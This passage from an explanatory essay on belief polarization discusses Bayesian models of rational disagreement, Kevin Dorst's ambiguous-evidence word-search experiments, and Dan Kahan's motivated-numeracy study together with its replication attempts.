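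This explanation works only if supporters and opponents both believed that the experts disagreed with them. Perhaps they did, but Lord and colleagues' measures don't show it. Jern and colleagues say that their models may not describe what the students were thinking, and conclude only that the study doesn't prove irrationality. Nor does it prove the students were rational, since an inventive modeller can find background beliefs that would justify many different responses.

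Their own experiment tried to control those background beliefs. They asked 417 people online to diagnose a patient who had one of four invented diseases, two of them "allozedic" and two "hypozedic". A chart showed how common each disease was. In a simplified version of the problem, the two hypozedic diseases account for 40% and 25% of patients, and the two allozedic ones for 30% and 5%, so a doctor should start out 65% confident that the disease is hypozedic. One test then indicates the 40% disease and another indicates the 5% disease. They can't both be right, and the result for the rare disease is much more likely to be the false one, so the doctor's confidence should rise to about 82%. A colleague whose chart had the "allozedic" and "hypozedic" labels swapped would become equally confident of the opposite. If the tests had instead indicated the 25% and 30% diseases, both doctors' confidence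 should have fallen to 50%.

Participants made one judgment after seeing the chart and another after seeing two conflicting test results. The results should have made them more certain in the polarization condition and less certain in the moderation condition. In the control condition, the tests named only the class of disease, so they should have changed nothing. Some participants also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate. Among these, 43% became more certain in the polarization condition, compared with 22% in the control condition, and 63% became less certain in the moderation condition, compared with 39% in the control condition. Among participants not asked this, the differences between conditions were in the same direction, but the most common response in the polarization condition was to become less certain rather than more.

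*Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2025) reports two repeats of the experiment, with 314 people and then with 1,206. In the polarization condition, 45% became more certain, compared with 31% in the control condition. But people's beliefs changed by about the same amount on average in these two conditions. The people who should have polarized did so less than a Bayesian would. In the best-fitting model, people consider only two possibilities at a time. In the larger study, attaching a 5% rise in the participant's taxes to one diagnosis had no detectable effect on how people responded to the tests.

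These results support the claim that people's prior beliefs affect the direction in which they revise their views, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. They are not evidence that people who polarize about politics apply the rule correctly.

### Beliefs that drift in a foreseeable direction

Some patterns of belief revision are irrational regardless of a person's background beliefs. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. A Bayesian can't do this because their present confidence must equal the average confidence they expect to have later (the martingale property).

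Alice satisfies it. Before she opens the résumé, she thinks it 54.8% likely that it will mention the *Directory*. If it does, she will go to 89.8%, and if it doesn't, she will drop to 23.9%. Her average later confidence is

$$0.548\times 89.8\% + 0.452\times 23.9\% = 60\%,$$

which is where she started. Bob would likewise go down to 21% or up to 50%, for an average of 40%. Someone who had already read the résumé could predict that the two managers were about to move apart, but Alice and Bob couldn't.

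In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that standard Bayesian models can't excuse much real polarization, because people can often predict how their own opinions will drift. For example, in 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of facts, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no view, but could predict that he would come to accept the distinction if he went to Oxford. Choosing Oxford was no evidence for the distinction, so a standard Bayesian who expected to become more confident of it there should have been more confident already.

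*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes at length another of Dorst's examples, in which a student called Nathan can't predict which side he will join. He is at 50% on whether abortion is wrong and on whether guns increase safety, and sees no connection between the two. But he knows that most people end up accepting both claims or rejecting both. He can therefore expect to become more confident that the claims are either both true or both false. In Danenberg's example, news of that sort makes people's opinions diverge, but no standard Bayesian could expect in advance to become more confident of it on average.

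### Dorst's word searches

Dorst concludes that either these people are irrational or the standard model is too narrow, and chooses the second. The standard model assumes that a rational person always knows what her evidence supports. Dorst calls evidence ambiguous when it is rational to be unsure what it supports.

The main example is a word puzzle. Haley knows that someone has tossed a fair coin and will show her a string of letters with gaps, such as P_A_ET. If the coin landed heads, some English word fits the string (here, "planet"), and if it landed tails, none does. She has seven seconds to look for a word. If she finds one, she knows the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may be missing something obvious.

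Suppose that when there is a word, she finds it half the time. On the standard account she learns only whether she found one. A quarter of the time she does and goes to 100%, and otherwise she drops to 1/3, for an average of 50%. Dorst adds that a string with a hidden word may look subtly word-like, and that Haley can respond to this without being sure that she has seen it. If she misses a word that is there, she should go to 2/3, and if there is no word, to 1/3. Her expected confidence in heads is then

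$$\tfrac14\times 1+\tfrac14\times\tfrac23+\tfrac12\times\tfrac13=\tfrac{7}{12}\approx 58\%.$$

She can foresee an average rise of 8 points in her confidence that there is a word, which violates the martingale property. Yet her opinions are never less accurate than on the standard account, and they are more accurate when she misses a word. Her confidence rises on average because it moves a long way towards the truth when there is a word and only a short way when there isn't.

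To test whether such searches push people apart, Dorst gave each of 250 people evidence about four coin tosses, two of which came up heads. For one group, a word fitted the string if the coin landed heads, and for another, if it landed tails. Average confidence in heads ended at 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. Two other groups saw marbles from an urn instead. A black marble settled how the coin had landed, while any other colour was weak evidence the other way, and it was clear how weak. These groups ended much closer together, at 54.6% and 48.1%.

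Difficult searches seem to divide people more than clear evidence does, but it is less certain that they do so for Dorst's reason. His theory predicts that people who fail to find a word will still be more confident that one exists when it does. Among those who said they hadn't found a word, average confidence was 42% when there was one and 39% when there wasn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Many people who said they had found a word were not very sure of it, so Dorst also tried counting people as having found one only if they were completely certain. The gap then grew to 52% against 45% and became statistically significant, but he had not originally planned this test.

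Another, less flattering explanation is that people just don't treat a failed search as evidence, which would also make the two groups move apart. People who saw strings with no solution stayed close to 50% on average, when in the simple model they should have dropped to 33%. The right figure depends, though, on how good they thought they were at such puzzles.

### Should Haley correct for the drift?

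A natural objection is that if Haley can predict the drift, she should correct for it. She has no good reason to do so before the search, because the coin is fair and 50% is right. She could lower her confidence afterwards, but Dorst replies that she doesn't know in which cases to do so. If she has found a word, she should stay at 100%. If she hasn't, lowering her confidence would make it more accurate if there is no word but less accurate if she has missed one, and she can't tell which is true.

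*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes this last step. Whatever Haley notices about the string, even a vague feeling that a word is there, is part of what she observes. She can estimate in advance how often she would have that feeling if the string contained a word and if it didn't. If she then updates accordingly, the drift disappears. On this view, people do drift predictably, because nobody can keep track of so many probabilities, but the drift shows that their reasoning has fallen short.

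The disagreement depends on how well Haley can judge her own confidence. In Dorst's model, she should be 2/3 confident that there is a word only when there is one she has missed. If she noticed that she was 2/3 confident and knew that this was rational, she could conclude that there was a word. Dorst answers that she may know how confident she is and still doubt that she should be that confident. This is plausible for a hunch about a word, but it makes the defence depend on self-doubt that record-keeping might remove. If Haley did hundreds of puzzles and wrote down her confidence each time, she would learn how often there was a word when she felt 2/3 sure.

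A commenter on the post tries to show that the drift exposes people to a sure loss. Suppose someone expects to be 52% confident of heads after the search. The commenter would buy two things from him: a ticket that pays $1 on heads, for $0.50, and a promise to hand over, after the search, a ticket that pays $1 on tails, for $0.48. The commenter would then get a certain $1 for $0.98. But the seller can refuse the second deal, because the coin is fair and the promise is worth $0.50 now, whatever he will think of the tails ticket later. Dorst also cites a proof that no pair of bets with fixed terms, one offered before the search and one after, can guarantee Haley a loss if she chooses rationally each time. A bookmaker could still gain about 8 cents a time on average by always buying the tails ticket after the search, at whatever price Haley then considered fair.

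The defence is weaker still for a long series of searches. At the start, Haley is about 50% confident that more than half of the coins will land heads. Suppose she can also predict, with 90% confidence, that she will end up at least 90% sure of it. Then she must expect that final confidence to be misplaced almost half the time, so she would not choose to complete the series. Dorst accepts this and calls the result a tragedy, because each step looks like an improvement but the whole series does not. To keep each step rational, Dorst has Haley forget the letters after every puzzle and requires her to expect better accuracy only on the questions she should care about. Dorst acknowledges that some readers will reject this weaker standard.

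This matters for Kelly's defence because Dorst treats looking for a flaw in a study as another search of this kind. Dorst thinks someone who knows she scrutinises selectively needn't make the correction Kelly asks for, since each search is likely to make her more accurate, and she may be better at finding flaws in arguments she already disagrees with. In a simulation of agents who always chose the search they expected to be most informative, two groups with different skills started at 50% and ended at averages of about 60% and 39%. But Dorst concedes that a person choosing a policy for her whole life would expect to be more accurate if she scrutinised both sides equally.

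## Kahan on beliefs that protect group identity

Kelly and the Bayesians judge a belief by how well it fits a person's evidence, whereas Dan Kahan asks how holding it affects her standing with the people she depends on. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, argue that some factual claims come to signal membership in groups whose members share a moral outlook. In many American towns, a woman who says that gun bans reduce crime is also telling her neighbours which side she is on. If her own side thinks the opposite, her friends may trust her less and she may even lose work. The result is what Kahan calls identity-protective cognition, which means handling evidence so as to keep the beliefs that mark membership of one's group.

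People protect their group identity in this way without meaning to, and only on a few topics. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. When a belief has become a sign of group membership, people don't need scientific knowledge to agree with their group, since anyone can tell what their friends think. But people who are good with evidence can also find support for the group's position that their friends would have missed.

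### What one person stands to gain or lose

Some invented figures show why this could be sensible. Suppose that the right gun policy is worth $1,000 to Maria, and that her opinion has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding which policy the country adopts. The value to her of getting the facts right is

$$\$1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000} = \$0.00001.$$

If she disagrees with her group, she runs a 10% risk of a social loss she would value at $500. The expected cost is $50, five million times as much.

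Suppose 100 million people are in Maria's position, they all keep their group's belief, and the country adopts the wrong policy as a result. Each has avoided an expected cost of $50 and lost $1,000. They would all have been $950 better off if everyone had followed the evidence and accepted the social consequences, but none of them could have made that happen alone. Kahan and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the science communications commons", by analogy with herders who each add one more cow to a shared pasture until the grass is gone. They stress that behaviour can be rational for an individual without being socially or morally desirable.

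The calculation counts only what the policy is worth to Maria. If the policy is worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the outcome has an expected value of $1,000 to the country. For someone who cared about strangers as much as about herself, getting the facts right would therefore be worth twenty times the social cost.

The argument also fails when a belief affects the believer's own safety. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, 2024) gives the example of scepticism about covid vaccines, which became a sign of membership in some conservative groups although it could lead to people's deaths. If refusing the vaccine adds even a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, that risk outweighs $50 for anyone who values their life at more than $500,000.

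### The motivated numeracy experiment

In 2013, Kahan and colleagues tested 1,111 American adults on numeracy, the ability and disposition to reason with numbers, and showed each of them a table of results from an invented study. Some read that the study concerned a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

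Most people compare the 223 with either the 75 or the 107 and conclude that the cream helps. But 75% of the patients who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the people who used the cream were more likely to get worse. Other participants were told that the same numbers described crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. On each topic, the researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the right answer, but both of these comparisons led to the wrong answer in every version.

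Overall, 59% of participants answered wrongly. On the skin cream question, numeracy made a large difference and politics a negligible one. Of the people in roughly the top tenth for numeracy, 75% answered that question correctly, but only 57% answered the gun ban question correctly. Liberal Democrats did better when the table showed that bans went with falling crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it showed that bans went with rising crime.

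The study became famous for finding that this partisan gap was larger among more numerate people. The researchers used a statistical model to compare people who had answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered seven. Partisans in the less numerate group were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, and those in the more numerate group were 45 points more likely. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be quite small.

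Numeracy helped people find the right answer mainly when that answer was welcome. It made conservatives 21 percentage points more likely to find a welcome answer and liberals 32 points more likely. For unwelcome answers, the increases were only 3 and 11 points, and could be due to chance. According to Kahan and colleagues, a numerate conservative who thinks at first glance that the table shows bans reduce crime feels threatened, does the arithmetic and discovers that it shows the opposite. If the table seems at first glance to show that bans increase crime, he stops there and gets the answer wrong.

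### Are the best reasoners too rational?

The experiment grew out of a dispute with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which Kahan recounts in a post for the Cultural Cognition Project. Sunstein had blamed public conflict over risks largely on quick, intuitive thinking, and wanted to give more decisions to expert agencies. When Kahan and others objected that he had ignored cultural loyalties, Sunstein answered that those loyalties influence factual beliefs largely because people's reasoning ability is limited.

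If that were right, people who reason better would disagree less along party lines. Kahan and colleagues found that better reasoners disagreed more, and concluded that citizens divide over such facts because they are "too rational" in pursuing what matters to them in everyday life. Kahan also cites surveys in which people most disposed to careful thinking were the most polarized about climate change and fracking. But McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little partisan disagreement on a wide range of contentious scientific issues, and found that people who reasoned better were broadly more likely to hold pro-science beliefs.

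### Does the result replicate?

In an early attempt to repeat the experiment, Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman (2017) tested only 55 participants and found no effect. Kahan and Peters replied in *Rumors of the “Non-Replication” of the “Motivated Numeracy Effect” are Greatly Exaggerated* that such a small study could not show that the effect was absent, and reported their own successful replication with 1,596 people. In emails that Gelman (2018) published, Ballarini agreed that "replication" had been the wrong word for those parts of the results.

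Larger studies by other researchers have been harder to answer. One is Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), which Glüer-Pagin and Spectre list among the studies that did not find the extra polarization.

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, recruited 746 people, mostly British, and replaced the gun ban with a stricter immigration policy that might increase or decrease radicalization. Participants read the table more accurately when its data suited their political outlook, but this bias was no greater among the more numerate. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money, so they could have missed a modest effect. They also asked everyone to spend ten minutes researching the topic online first, and had no comparison group that skipped this step.

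Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) ran the strongest test, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used a representative panel of 2,355 adults because Kahan had argued that replications need samples that represent the American public, and they checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They kept the numbers from the original study and covered five topics, including gun control. People were 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy about equally whether or not the answer was welcome. On gun control, the partisan gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 points among the more numerate half. This reverses the original pattern, although the difference could be due to chance.

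By their count, one independent team had replicated the original finding, six had failed to, and three, including Persson and colleagues, had mixed results. One of the six failed replications, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no partisan bias among 1,114 people who read tables about masks, lockdowns and vaccines.

In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) again found bias but no sign that numeracy increased it. They ran two experiments, each with about 1,000 British participants. The political table concerned whether generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. The researchers compared people with very high and very low scores on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. In the second experiment, 64% of high scorers were right when the table showed that extremism had risen, but only 31% when it showed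 that it had fallen. When they saw the table again with the percentages filled in, 64% and 62% were right. Nobody saw the table a second time without the percentages, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same problem twice.

So partisan bias in reading these tables is fairly well established, but the extra bias among numerate people is not, and Kahan's case against Sunstein depended on that extra bias. The evidence does not clearly support Sunstein's side either. If weak reasoning were the whole problem, better reasoners should have been less partisan, but across the five topics in the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, they were more accurate and just as partisan.

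### Checking a surprising answer

The bias may also have nothing to do with identity. A diner who expects a bill of about $40 and gets one for $400 will check the addition. If the bill comes to $38, she will probably just pay, even if it is wrong. She isn't protecting her membership of any group. Someone who already believes that gun bans reduce crime will be surprised by a table that seems to show the opposite, and may check it for that reason alone. Since numerate people are better at checking, surprise could also produce the pattern Kahan found.

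Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand object that although Kahan's design keeps the numbers the same and changes only their political meaning, liberals and conservatives differ in their existing beliefs about guns as well as their group membership. According to Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, Kahan replies that identity shapes both the earlier belief and the reading of the new evidence, which makes it look as if one causes the other. This may be true, but his experiment can't establish it.

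Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of political identity from that of prior beliefs by accounting for what participants already believed about each topic. The effect of political identity fell only from 9 points to 8, and prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. This is some evidence for an identity motive, but it is not decisive, because a short questionnaire may not capture how confident people were or what evidence they had.

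Gustafsson and colleagues argue that the answers are irrational either way. People were asked what the table showed, so their opinions about whether prayer rooms encourage extremism were irrelevant. This seems right about the answers, but it is less clear that people were unreasonable to check only the tables that surprised them. Doing so is much like the closer scrutiny of unwelcome evidence that Kelly defends.

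Glüer-Pagin and Spectre raise a different problem, which would remain even if the numeracy effect had replicated perfectly. Kahan defines motivated reasoning as unconsciously giving evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits one's group. But the numerate conservative who does the arithmetic because he feels threatened works out correctly what the table shows, just as he would for a skin cream. His political feelings explain why he made the effort but don't distort his reasoning, so he doesn't fit Kahan's definition.

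They also notice a gap in Kahan's explanation. Numerate people did the calculation for the skin cream, which didn't threaten them, so the absence of a threat doesn't explain why they failed to do it when the gun table seemed to support their views. Perhaps they were afraid of finding something they wouldn't like. That would have given them a motive to stop reasoning, but they still wouldn't have distorted any evidence. Some philosophers would say their belief is unjustified anyway, because they should have checked.

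### A useful belief without evidence

Even if Kahan is right about the mechanism, the $50 gives Maria a practical reason to keep her belief but is not evidence about whether gun bans reduce crime. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre say that beliefs formed in this way are certainly epistemically irrational. Kahan and colleagues need not disagree, since they defend "expressive rationality", meaning that the way people process information helps them show their commitment to the groups that define them.

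Maria also could not decide to believe something for $50. If someone offered her the money to believe that the number of stars is even, she would not know how to do it. An unconscious habit of reading evidence in her group's favour might be rational. But a habit is hard to confine to topics where mistakes do little harm, and one that saves her $50 on guns could kill her if she applied it to vaccines.

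All these experiments test how people read new evidence, not how they respond when evidence they have already used is withdrawn, as in a debriefing. The payoff argument extends easily to that case. Suppose Maria came to believe that gun bans increase crime because of a study, and the journal then retracts it. Her friends still think the same, so giving up the belief would still cost her an expected $50. Kahan's account suggests she would look for reasons to distrust the retraction. To test this, researchers could debrief people about false evidence for a partisan claim and for a neutral one, and see whether the partisan belief survived better.

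Protecting group identity doesn't seem to explain the original debriefing experiments. No group required the students in the suicide-note study to think they were good or bad at spotting fake notes, and observers also kept the false impression. In the study by Gonçalves and colleagues, people underreacted even to retractions about coloured balls.

### Believing and professing

Maria's friends can judge her beliefs only by what she says and does, so it seems she could avoid the $50 cost by repeating the group's view while privately following the evidence.

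A defender of Kahan can reply that pretending is tiring and that people slip up. On the figures above, an accurate private opinion about gun policy is worth a thousandth of a cent to her, so if pretending is any trouble at all, she is better off believing what she says. This reply works only for beliefs with no other use. For example, a man who fears covid but depends on the good opinion of a group that opposes the vaccine would do best to mock it in public and get it in private.

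The same distinction makes surveys hard to interpret, because someone may give the partisan answer to support their side without believing it. The results of Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that this was not the main reason for partisan answers in their experiment. People who only wanted to support their side could have given the same answer after the percentages appeared, but many participants switched to the correct one. They had probably misread the table the first time. Their opinions about prayer rooms may not have changed, since a person can accept what a table shows and still distrust the study it came from.
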